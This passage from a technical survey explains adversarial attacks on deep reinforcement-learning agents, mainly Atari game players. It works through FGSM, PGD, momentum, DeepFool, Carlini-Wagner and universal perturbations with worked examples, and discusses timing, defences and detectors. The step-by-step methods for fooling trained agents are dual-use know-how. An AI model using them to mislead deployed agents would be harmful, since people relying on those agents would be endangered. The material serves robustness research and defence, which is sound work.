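An ℓ1 limit is also shared across the values, but each unit of change counts equally toward it, no matter which value changes. A unit of change to value i raises the loss by |gᵢ|. The attacker therefore puts the whole change into the value with the largest |gᵢ|, which raises the loss by about ε max|gᵢ|. In an image, that pixel soon reaches black or white, and the attacker moves on to the pixel with the next largest |gᵢ|.

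### A four-pixel example

In a hypothetical example, an image has four pixels, o = (0.70, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05), and backpropagation gives the gradient g = (2.0, −1.4, 0.5, −0.2). The absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 4.1, its Euclidean length is 2.5, and its largest entry is 2.0. With ε = 0.1 under every norm, the predicted rises in the loss are 0.41 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.20 for ℓ1.

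This comparison favours ℓ∞, because the same budget allows more total change under that norm. The ℓ∞ attacker changes the four pixels by 0.4 in total, and the ℓ1 attacker by only 0.1. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by matching the budgets to a perturbation that changes each of the d values by ε. Its ℓ2 norm, ε√d, became the budget for the ℓ2 attack, and its ℓ1 norm, εd, became the budget for the ℓ1 attack. For four pixels and ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 budget is 0.2 and the ℓ1 budget is 0.4.

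| | ℓ∞, budget 0.1 | ℓ2, budget 0.2 | ℓ1, budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ, ignoring the pixel range | (0.10, −0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | (0.160, −0.112, 0.040, −0.016) | (0.40, 0, 0, 0) |
| Predicted rise in the loss | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Image within the range 0–1 | (0.80, 0.40, 0.30, 0) | (0.860, 0.388, 0.240, 0.034) | (1.00, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05) |
| Predicted rise within the range | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

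The lower half of the table limits pixel values to between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Under ℓ∞, the fourth pixel would drop to −0.05, and clipping it to 0 reduces the predicted rise by 0.01. Under ℓ1, the first pixel reaches white after a change of 0.30, so the attacker applies the remaining 0.10 to the second pixel. A program that only clipped the first pixel would leave that 0.10 unused and achieve a predicted rise of only 0.60.

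Some implementations do not clip automatically. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as a setting of the FGSM function in CleverHans, a widely used attack library. A tester who leaves it off may count images that no camera or screen could produce as successful attacks.

With the corrected budgets, the ℓ1 attack goes from weakest to strongest in the example. Any perturbation that moves each value by at most ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d, and any perturbation within that ℓ2 budget has an ℓ1 norm of at most εd. The ℓ2 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attacker, and the ℓ1 attacker can use every perturbation available to either. For any gradient, the ℓ1 attack does at least as well as the other two as long as the linear approximation holds. All three tie if every gradient entry has the same size,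 and the gap widens as the gradient concentrates on fewer pixels.

For the Atari agents, d is 28,224 and the smallest budgets are around ε = 0.001. The ℓ2 budget is then 0.001 × 168 = 0.168. The ℓ1 budget is 28.2, which is enough to change about 28 inputs from black to white, or seven in each of the four stacked frames.

### The first attacks on trained agents

Huang and colleagues described their 2017 study as the first to use adversarial examples against a reinforcement-learning agent at test time. They chose FGSM because it takes little compute, and accepted that a slower method might succeed more often.

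They attacked agents for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained five networks with each of DQN, TRPO and A3C, starting from different random weights. They kept the networks that scored within 80% of the best result over the last ten training iterations, up to three for each combination of game and algorithm. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one that qualified. The TRPO and A3C agents each trained for 200 million steps, and the DQN agents for two days.

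In many cases, the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so the attacker must be able to write fractions of a level into the network's input.

At equal ε, the ℓ1 attack lowered returns the most. This is unsurprising given the nested budgets, but it wasn't guaranteed, because the derivation assumes small changes and the ℓ1 attack takes individual pixels all the way to black or white. The attack succeeded because the gradient at the clean image still identified pixels that mattered after such a large change. A few fully changed pixels can be easy to see, so the result does not make sparse perturbations better for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Huang and colleagues recommend the ℓ1 attack when the change need not be imperceptible.

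The best-known example comes from a DQN agent playing Pong. On the clean observation, the agent picks a good action for meeting the ball. The ℓ1 perturbation adds a second, false ball below the real one, and the agent misses the real ball and loses the point. The ℓ∞ perturbation also makes the agent lose the point, but it doesn't visibly change the image.

The agent's response would have been sensible if the false ball had been real. The derivation explains why the ball appears. The largest gradients lie on the pixels that most affect the choice of action, and in Pong those are the places where a ball would require a different move. The resized ball is only about two pixels in size, so an ℓ1 budget of 28 is more than enough to draw one.

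DQN agents were more vulnerable than TRPO and A3C agents, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One plausible reason is that TRPO and A3C agents sample their actions, so an agent that slightly prefers a wrong action still takes the right one fairly often. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the three algorithms trained for different amounts of time or experience, only the DQN attack needed an artificial softmax, and no combination of algorithm and game had more than three agents.

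### Transfer to agents the attacker has not seen

Huang and colleagues also measured how well the attack works without the victim's weights. They used a substitute network instead, trained with either the same algorithm as the victim or a different one, and tried every pairing of substitute and victim among the networks they had kept.

Perturbations computed using an agent trained with a different algorithm were the least effective, but they still lowered returns substantially in most games, particularly at larger values of ε. Keeping the weights secret therefore protected these agents somewhat, but not much against an attacker who could train their own agent.

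The ℓ1 attack lost the least effectiveness when transferred across algorithms, and for most games and algorithms it worked nearly as well as on the network it was computed for. One possible explanation is that any competent Pong agent has to track the ball, so a convincing false ball should mislead agents with different weights. An ℓ∞ perturbation adds up thousands of tiny effects, many of which may depend on the details of one network. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and in games with many moving objects the ℓ1 perturbation may not resemble any object.

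### Where the linear approximation fails

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean observation, and uses it for the whole step. This is reliable for a linear classifier, where the loss always rises in the same direction, but in a deep network that direction can change during the step.

Huang and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that deep networks often learn piecewise linear functions with "surprisingly large pieces". The Atari networks are piecewise linear because each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. The Q-values are therefore exactly linear in the pixels until some unit switches on or off, after which they follow a different linear function.

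Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that computes every point at which a network switches from one linear function to another along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it to classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, following the line from an image to the FGSM version that the network misclassified. The line crossed many linear pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction, so the linear argument does not hold strictly. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average.

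Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples. It does rule out the strict version of that assumption, but FGSM had fooled the network on every one of these images, so the attack evidently works under a weaker assumption. The change in the loss depends only on the gradient's component along δ, summed over the path, and the rest of the gradient can vary wildly without affecting it. The average error over whole gradients can therefore be large even when the predicted change in the loss is roughly right, or at least has the right sign. The path is also very short in the Atari attacks at ε = 0.001, so it should cross fewer pieces.

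At larger budgets, the step can overshoot. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss at a rate of 2 for the first 0.03 and then lowers it at a rate of 1. With ε = 0.03, FGSM raises the loss by 0.06. With ε = 0.1, the initial slope implies a rise of 0.2, but the loss ends up 0.01 below its starting value. A larger budget can therefore weaken a one-step attack, though it could never weaken an attack that found the best perturbation within the budget. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also describes the single step as inadequate for finding effective attack points.

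In the original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM perturbations. Its error rate was 17.9% when the attack used its own gradients, but 19.6% when the perturbations came from an ordinary classifier. An attacker who has the target's weights should do at least as well as one who has only another classifier's, so this small difference shows that the classifier's own gradient did not lead to the most harmful perturbations.

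The training method also affects how long a network's gradient remains useful. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with supervised ones. The reinforcement-learning models had smaller input gradients, and their direction changed more from step to step during an attack. Smaller gradients don't shorten the FGSM step, because taking the sign or dividing by the length discards the gradient's magnitude, but they reduce the increase in loss that the attacker can expect. The unstable direction is a more serious problem for a one-step attack, which never recomputes the gradient.

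### FGSM as a baseline

Researchers still use FGSM on agents because it takes little computation and is easy to reproduce. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* uses it instead of stronger methods to save computation. The victim commands an army in the strategy game StarCraft II, and its input includes a 256 by 256 picture of the map. Partly trained agents appeared to resist the perturbations better than fully trained ones.

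*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) includes FGSM as one of three gradient attacks in a library for testing agents. The library uses the ℓ∞ form for agents that choose from a list of actions and an ℓ2 limit for agents with continuous actions. The paper's tests use a lunar lander with 8 observed quantities and a driving task with 25, so they offer little guidance on attacks against images.

FGSM is a weaker benchmark for new attacks than it used to be. Wang and colleagues compare their attack on DreamerV3 with five others, but not with FGSM. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes FGSM and reports that it left obvious noise on frames of Pong and Chopper Command. A smaller perturbation budget made the noise less visible but weakened the attack. The sign step makes this trade-off worse because it changes even the pixels that barely affect the decision.

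### One-step attacks in training

The attack takes little compute, which matters more in training, where it has to run millions of times. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their classifier on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version, and recomputed the perturbations as the weights changed.

In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fischer, Stalder and colleagues used one-step attacks to perturb the frames from which Atari agents played during training. They tested an ordinary DQN and their own system, RS-DQN, which has two networks. One learns Q-values in the usual way, and the other, the student, learns to choose the same actions even when its frames are perturbed. Only the student plays. The table gives average scores over 15 games, with and without a stronger four-step attack at test time.

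| Agent | Freeway, no test attack | Freeway, test attack | Bank Heist, no test attack | Bank Heist, test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 33.0 | 0.0 | 222.0 | 3.3 |
| DQN, one-step attack during play in training | 21.7 | 22.5 | 220.0 | 45.3 |
| RS-DQN | 29.3 | 27.9 | 112.7 | 121.3 |
| RS-DQN, one-step attack during play in training | 32.9 | 32.5 | 238.7 | 190.7 |

Training under a one-step attack made the ordinary DQN somewhat more resistant to the four-step attack, but lowered its clean score on Freeway by a third. The same training improved all four scores for RS-DQN. Training on one-step perturbations can therefore help an agent resist a stronger attack, at least in these two games.

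More recent work also uses one-step attacks outside Atari. Schott and colleagues fine-tune a HalfCheetah agent against one-step ℓ2 attacks. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses FGSM and a multi-step attack to train an agent that regulates a power grid.

The most careful comparison of training times comes from image classifiers. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network with more than twenty methods and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, training with a multi-step attack and averaged weights gave 50.5% accuracy in about 7,000 seconds. NuAT, the best one-step method, gave 50.1% in about 2,900 seconds, and plain FGSM training gave 37.3% in about 2,000. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, one-step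 methods surpassed only the multi-step version listed without weight averaging, which reached 44.3%.

Plain FGSM training also carries a risk that the 37.3% does not reflect, because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against a ten-step attack during training. Later versions can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack used to train it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded accuracy under a ten-step attack falling from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data.

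Pan repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and a multi-step attack also fell, from 0.82 to 0. The single gradient no longer pointed towards harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on harmless ones.

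According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a random displacement before the gradient step can prevent the collapse. It doesn't do so reliably, however. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the method's accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs, against 0.2 for NuAT. Pan's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights and return to it whenever accuracy under the ten-step attack drops. This works only with a strengthened form of one-step training, because under plain FGSM training the average eventually drifts too.

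These measurements come from classifiers, and an agent trained on FGSM perturbations might not collapse in the same way. But if it did, testing it only with FGSM would not reveal the collapse.

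## Attacks that take many gradient steps

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one full-size step. An attacker with more time can take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues described for image classifiers in 2017. It needs the same white-box access as FGSM and works with any of the losses above. Ten steps are enough to make the performance of undefended Atari agents collapse. Attacks on robots and web agents built on vision-language models use the same loop.

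### Projected gradient descent

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K.

1. Draw a random δ within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each entry is a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss L at o + δ.
3. Take a step. Under ℓ∞, δ becomes δ + α sign(g), and under ℓ2 it becomes δ + α g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project δ onto the norm ball, the set of perturbations within the budget.
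5. Clip o + δ to the valid range of pixel values.
6. Return to step 2 until K steps are complete.

The method has "descent" in its name because raising L is the same as lowering −L. A careful attacker runs the method from several random starts and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss.

Projection replaces δ with the nearest perturbation in the ball. Under ℓ∞, this limits each entry separately:

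δᵢ ← max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ))

Under ℓ2, it shortens the whole array without changing its direction:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

With ε = 0.2, for example, δ = (0.3, −0.4) becomes (0.2, −0.2) under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the original δ has length 0.5, so it is scaled down to length 0.2 and becomes (0.12, −0.16). The clipping in step 5 cannot push δ back out of the ball, because the clean pixels already lie in the valid range and clipping only moves entries of δ towards zero.

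The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues (2016) is an earlier form of PGD that starts from the clean image instead of a random point. In their survey, Schott and colleagues also list the Frank–Wolfe attack, a variant that avoids projection. At each step, it finds the point in the ball that has the largest inner product with the current gradient g, which under ℓ∞ is ε sign(g), and moves δ part of the way towards it. Because the ball is convex, δ never leaves it.

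### A two-pixel example

Take a hypothetical image with two pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 1 and the loss

L = δ₁ + δ₂ − 3δ₁δ₂

Its derivatives are 1 − 3δ₂ for the first pixel and 1 − 3δ₁ for the second. At the clean image both derivatives are 1, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget. The table compares FGSM with sign steps of 0.25 from two starting points.

| Attack | Path of δ | Final L |
|---|---|---|
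| FGSM | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | −1 |
| Small steps from zero | (0, 0) → (0.25, 0.25) → (0.5, 0.5) → (0.25, 0.25) → … | 0.31 or 0.25 |
| Small steps from (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) → (0.75, −0.25) → (1, −0.5) → (1, −0.75) → (1, −1) | 3 |

FGSM leaves the loss lower than it was at the start. The term −3δ₁δ₂ curves the loss surface, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other. Raising either pixel increases the loss only while the other has been raised by less than 1/3. The gradient at the clean image doesn't reflect this interaction, because the term's first derivatives are zero there.

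Recomputing the gradient corrects the overshoot but doesn't find the best perturbation. Starting from zero, the attack steps past 1/3, steps back, and repeats this forever. Smaller steps would bring it closer to (1/3, 1/3), where L is only 1/3. That point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The attack can't find the rising directions because the two derivatives are equal whenever the two pixels have changed equally, so the pixels keep moving together.

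Starting at (0.5, 0) breaks this tie. The derivatives are now 1 and −0.5, so the two pixel values move apart. After four steps the loss reaches 3, the highest value the budget allows. The third step would have taken the first pixel to 1.25, but the projection keeps it at 1.

A random start usually has the same effect. If the attacker draws it uniformly from the square and takes steps of 0.25, about 88% of runs reach 3 and the rest get stuck near the saddle. With steps of 0.1, about 95% reach 3, but they need more iterations. With two independent starts and steps of 0.25, both get stuck only about 1.4% of the time.

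Real images almost never have such perfect symmetry, so the example exaggerates the danger of starting from zero. But a random start is essential for the action-difference losses of Zhang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues, because their gradient is exactly zero at the clean observation.

The step size also limits how far the attack can move a pixel. A pixel that starts at one edge of the budget must move 2ε to reach the other. The ten-step attacks in *ARB4WM* started from the clean image and used steps of ε/10, so a pixel reached the edge of its budget only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD included in AutoAttack, adjusts its own step size, so an evaluator doesn't have to tune it by hand.

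### Momentum

When the gradient changes direction from step to step, sign steps can cancel each other out. Dong and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem by keeping a running sum of gradients:

vₖ = μ vₖ₋₁ + gₖ/‖gₖ‖₁

δₖ = δₖ₋₁ + α sign(vₖ)

The decay factor μ controls how much weight older gradients keep. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops one steep point from dominating the sum. Suppose the normalized gradient entries for one pixel are 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 in four successive steps. Plain sign steps move the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running sums are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the pixel moves up four times. Schott and colleagues say that momentum also helps perturbations transfer to other networks. Momentum would not help the attack that starts from zero in the two-pixel example, because both running sums remain equal.

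An attack with Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at δ + μv, the point where the accumulated momentum is about to carry the perturbation. If the loss starts to fall there, the attack can change direction one step earlier. Korkmaz applied this idea to attacks on agents in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain* (2020). *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) presents the resulting attack as the successor of the iterative and momentum attacks on classifiers, and *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same point for computing the gradient.

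Schott and colleagues describe Korkmaz's attack differently, saying that the momentum runs over the time steps of the game and that each frame needs only one forward and one backward pass. That would make it a one-step attack that reuses gradients from earlier frames and needs much less computation than PGD. It could work well because consecutive frames are so similar that a gradient from the previous frame is often still useful. The stored direction would become less accurate as objects move and frames shift through the stack.

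*ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022) combines several of these techniques in attacks designed for agents. Each of its three attacks first moves every pixel up or down at random by α, then takes several gradient steps. One uses plain gradients, one adds momentum, and one uses Adam, an optimiser common in network training. Adam divides the running average of each pixel's gradient by the typical recent size of that gradient, so a pixel moves almost a full step if its gradient keeps the same sign and barely moves if the sign keeps reversing.

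Ali and colleagues tested DQN agents on Pong, Bank Heist and Road Runner and a PPO agent on a simulated walker, and perturbed the observations at every time step. They report that their attacks outperform existing gradient-based ones in most settings, including against agents trained to resist attacks. The momentum version did best, especially when the attacker aimed for a chosen action. They argue that PGD converges poorly in such cases because it lacks momentum. For the targeted tests, they picked the target actions at random, which allows a controlled comparison of optimisers but gives little evidence of how much harm a well-chosen target would do.

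### The smallest perturbation that changes the action

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest δ that changes the agent's action. An evaluator can use the size of that δ to measure how close each decision is to a boundary between two actions.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2016, approximates each boundary by a flat one. For a DQN agent that prefers a*, let G be the lead of a* over a rival action a, and let w be the gradient of Q(o, a) − Q(o, a*) with respect to the observation. If the Q-values were linear, the shortest perturbation that ties the two actions would be

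δ = (G/‖w‖₂²) w

with length G/‖w‖₂. DeepFool computes this length for every rival, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats from there until the action changes. In practice it must go slightly past the boundary, because the two actions are only tied on it.

The Q-values in the earlier example were 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1. If w has length 2 for the second action and 10 for the third, the boundaries are 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 1.9/10 = 0.19 away. DeepFool therefore moves the observation toward the third action's boundary, although that action's Q-value is much lower than the second's.

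The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 is slower but usually finds smaller perturbations. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) restates it for agents as a search for the shortest distance at which the policy prefers a chosen action other than its best one. With a target action a_t, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(o + δ)

over all δ that keep the pixels in range, where

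f(x) = max( max over a ≠ a_t of Q(x, a) − Q(x, a_t), −κ )

The function f is positive while some other action scores higher than the target. With κ = 0, it drops to zero once the target's score matches the highest score among the other actions. A larger κ requires the target to outscore every other action by κ, which makes the result less fragile.

The constant c sets the price of failing to change the action, relative to the price of a large perturbation. Suppose that the target trails by 0.5 and that moving a distance t in the best direction reduces the gap to 0.5 − 2t. The attacker then minimises

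t² + c · max(0.5 − 2t, 0)

With c = 0.1, the minimum is at t = 0.1, where the gap is still 0.3, so the agent doesn't change its action. The attack starts to succeed at c = 0.25, where the minimum reaches the boundary at t = 0.25. In this linear example, a larger c gives the same minimum. In a real network, a larger c may make the steps follow the gradient of f so strongly that they overshoot the boundary and settle on a needlessly large δ.

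No single value of c suits every frame or every agent. For example, multiplying all rewards by ten would lower the threshold above from 0.25 to 0.025. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for c, raising it after a failure, lowering it after a success and keeping the smallest δ that worked. Each value they try requires a complete optimisation, which accounts for much of the attack's computation.

The elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues (2018) adds β‖δ‖₁ to the Carlini–Wagner objective. The ℓ2 term favours small changes to many pixels, but the ℓ1 term adds β per unit of change, however small the change is. The attack therefore leaves a pixel unchanged if changing it would reduce c · f by less than β per unit, which makes the perturbation sparser.

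The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) of Papernot and colleagues (2016) limits ℓ0, the number of changed values. In each round, it computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input. It then picks the pixels whose change would most favour the target action over the others, and changes them by a large amount. Each round takes one backward pass per action. Pong has six actions in the usual Atari interface, so 100 rounds would take 600 backward passes for one observation.

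Minimum-norm attacks, like the untargeted losses, often make the agent choose an action that is almost as good, so a low average norm does not imply a large loss of return. The targeted form avoids this only if the attacker can identify a harmful action. The norm also has no upper limit, so the Carlini–Wagner attack may succeed on every frame by making δ as large as necessary. A fair comparison with PGD has to count perturbations larger than PGD's budget as failures.

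### What the extra steps cost

An attack that takes K gradient steps needs K backward passes for every frame. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that the first attacks on agents, including one on a Pong agent in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), took only one step because reinforcement learning already takes so much computation.

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) measured how much time an attacker has to compute a perturbation between frames. At 60 frames a second, a new Atari frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. On their graphics card, a DQN agent playing Pong used part of that time to respond, leaving the attacker 16.3 milliseconds. An FGSM perturbation took 1.3 milliseconds. The table combines this figure with Schott and colleagues' rough counts of gradient computations,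 assuming that every step takes as long as FGSM.

| Attack | Gradient computations per frame | Estimated time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1.3 ms |
| Momentum attack | tens | 13 ms or more |
| PGD, DeepFool | tens to hundreds | 13 ms to more than 130 ms |
| Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack | thousands to tens of thousands | 1.3 s to more than 13 s |

About twelve steps would fit into one frame for this agent. For the PPO and A2C agents in the same study, FGSM took 2.1 milliseconds and the limit was 15.7 milliseconds, so only seven steps would fit. On that hardware, a ten-step PGD attack could run in real time against the first agent but not against the other two. A faster card would allow more steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack would miss at least 78 frames while computing one perturbation.

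Hussenot and colleagues argued that even one backward pass per frame is too slow for real time, but these measurements contradict that for Atari. Tekgul and Marchal also rule out iterative attacks because, they say, the attacker would have to query the agent repeatedly and reset the environment. PGD with white-box access requires neither, because the attacker can run all the steps on a copy of the network while the game waits for the next frame.

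Ali and colleagues report that their attacks are nine times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also note that most studies on when to attack an agent used Carlini–Wagner to compute the perturbations, so those studies reduced the number of attacked frames but not the computation each one required.

### One perturbation for every frame

An attacker can avoid the time limit by finishing the computation before the episode begins. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin found that an untargeted attack on an agent's observations still worked when they reduced it to one constant perturbation. Tekgul and Marchal built on universal adversarial perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had developed to make a classifier fail on almost any image.

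The attacker builds the perturbation δ from a recording of one episode and a copy of the victim's network. The attacker keeps only the critical states, those in which the softmax of the Q-values varies across actions at least as much as it does on average. Starting with δ = 0, the attacker goes through these states one by one. If δ already changes the agent's action, the attacker leaves δ unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that changes the action, adds it to δ, and limits each entry of δ to ±ε. The process stops when δ changes the action in 95% of the states or when the attacker reaches an iteration limit.

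The attack has two versions. UAP-S gives each of the four stacked pictures its own perturbation, while UAP-O uses the same one for all four, computed by averaging the DeepFool step over the pictures. The difference matters when an attacker can alter only incoming frames. Tekgul and Marchal describe an agent that builds a new stack at every fourth frame, so each picture appears in only one stack, and UAP-S can add the perturbation for that picture's position when it arrives. If stacks overlap, as they do in many Atari agents, each picture carries its perturbation through all four positions, and only UAP-O's perturbation is correct in every position.

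Tekgul and Marchal compared these attacks with FGSM and with OSFW, an attack by Xiao and colleagues that averages the gradients over the first states of an episode and then takes one sign step. OSFW must pause the game while it computes the perturbation. Tekgul and Marchal's variant, OSFW(U), computes the perturbation from a recorded episode and reuses it in all later episodes. The figures below are average returns over ten episodes for DQN agents at ε = 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. The last column is for an agent that Zhang and colleagues trained to resist perturbations, tested at ε = 0.02.

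| Attack | Computation before play | Computation during play | Pong | Freeway | Pong, resistant agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.0 | 34.0 | 21.0 |
| FGSM | – | 1.3 ms per frame | −21.0 | 0.0 | −14.6 |
| OSFW | – | 5.3 s per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 | −20.5 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms per frame | −21.0 | 0.5 | −21.0 |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms per frame | −21.0 | 2.1 | −20.6 |
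| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms per frame | −19.8 | 4.0 | −20.6 |

A Pong score of −21 means the agent loses every point. For the undefended agents, one reusable perturbation did nearly as much damage as a new one for each frame. The same was true of most other combinations of game and training algorithm in the study, which also covered Breakout and agents trained with PPO and A2C. UAP-S more than halved the return in every combination at ε = 0.004 and above. At ε = 0.01, every attack ruined the agent's performance in every combination except PPO on Freeway. Random noise of the same size caused no significant drop.

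FGSM needed the smallest budgets on the undefended agents. Against the resistant Pong agent, it did less damage on average than any of the reusable perturbations, even though it could compute a new perturbation for every frame. Its results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Still, the best perturbation for each frame must raise the loss at least as much as a constant one, so this result suggests that a single gradient step was not finding the best perturbation.

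An ε of 0.02 is about five times the limit used in training, which was 1/255, or about 0.004. At 0.01, the agent still won every point under every attack. A resistant Freeway agent kept about 21 of its 30 points even at 0.05, and it scored almost the same under all five attacks. This may mean that the agent had fallen back on one fixed behaviour, such as always walking forward.

A single constant pattern can work because Atari frames are so similar. The background is fixed, and many hidden units probably respond the same way across frames, so their gradients point in similar directions. Tekgul and Marchal tested how much OSFW(U) depends on this similarity by using it against a classifier of ordinary photographs. It changed the label of at most 30% of the images, compared with a published figure of 78% for the universal perturbation that UAP-S relies on. Averaging gradients works when the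 inputs are similar, while repeated DeepFool steps can correct the perturbation for inputs on which it still fails.

A constant perturbation can also get past a defence that relies on changes between frames. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, and ignores the observed frame if the two lead to different decisions. It restored the Pong agent's score to 21.0 under FGSM at ε = 0.01, but only to 0.7 under UAP-S and 0.4 under UAP-O, and it had no effect against OSFW(U). This is probably because the earlier frames contain the same pattern, which carries over into the prediction.

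The agent's behaviour can still reveal the attack. Tekgul and Marchal built a detector that ignores the image and records how often each action follows another. It raises an alarm when these frequencies differ too much from those in undisturbed play. In Pong, it detected all five attacks without false alarms. It did less well in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before the detector has recorded enough actions. It also relies on the attacker perturbing the whole episode, so attacking fewer frames may avoid the alarm while doing less damage.

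### One perturbation for each action

*CopyCAT*, an attack by Hussenot and colleagues, uses a small set of perturbations instead of one. For each action a, the attacker computes a mask δₐ that makes the victim choose that action regardless of what the frame contains. During play, a second policy selects the action the victim should take, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the newest frame. This lets the attacker give the victim a different goal instead of only making it fail.

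To compute the masks, Hussenot and colleagues recorded 10,000 observations from the victim. For each action, they looked for the mask that maximises the average of

log π(a | stack with δₐ added to the newest frame) − α‖δₐ‖₂

with no entry larger than ε. Here α is a penalty weight that keeps the mask faint. The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward large masks and contradict its stated purpose. The optimisation resembles PGD, with gradient steps on small batches of observations, each followed by a projection onto the ℓ∞ ball. The difference is that one δₐ has to serve all the recorded frames.

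Changing individual actions does not prove control over an agent's behaviour, because a few failures at critical moments can ruin an otherwise successful plan. Hussenot and colleagues therefore chose games in which Rainbow, an improved successor of DQN, scores higher than DQN. They attacked a DQN agent with masks meant to make it act as a Rainbow agent would. If the DQN agent's score rises to Rainbow's level, the attack must be steering its behaviour, since an attack that merely disrupted the agent would lower the score. For comparison, they ran a targeted FGSM attack that also changed only the newest frame and aimed for the same Rainbow agent's actions.

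They report that the masks could make a trained agent's behaviour match the desired policy, even on frames outside the recording. This test is harder than it may seem, because the masks have to work on stacks unlike any that the attacker used to compute them. The earlier frames in the recording are clean, but during an attack the three older frames in the stack already carry masks, often for different actions.

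## What the norm budget measures and what it misses

Almost every attack described so far either keeps δ within a norm budget or minimizes its norm. How much change a budget such as ε = 0.01 allows depends on the scale of the pixel values and on where the attacker adds the perturbation. A norm also measures only the size of a change, not whether anyone would notice it or whether the frame still shows the same scene.

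### Grey levels and rounding

On the 0–1 scale, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so multiplying an ℓ∞ budget by 255 converts it into grey levels. Two neighbouring pixels that started out equal can end up differing by up to twice the budget, because one can go up while the other goes down.

| ε on the 0–1 scale | Largest change, in grey levels | Largest new contrast, in grey levels |
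|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255 | 0.51 |
| 1/255 ≈ 0.004 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 | 16 |
| 16/255 ≈ 0.063 | 16 | 32 |

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the attacker uses ε = 0.001. The perturbed value is 120.255 or 119.745, and both round to 120. Huang and colleagues point out that saving the frame in 8 bits therefore erases the whole ℓ∞ perturbation. Their ℓ1 perturbation at the matched budget survives rounding because it turns a few pixels fully black or white.

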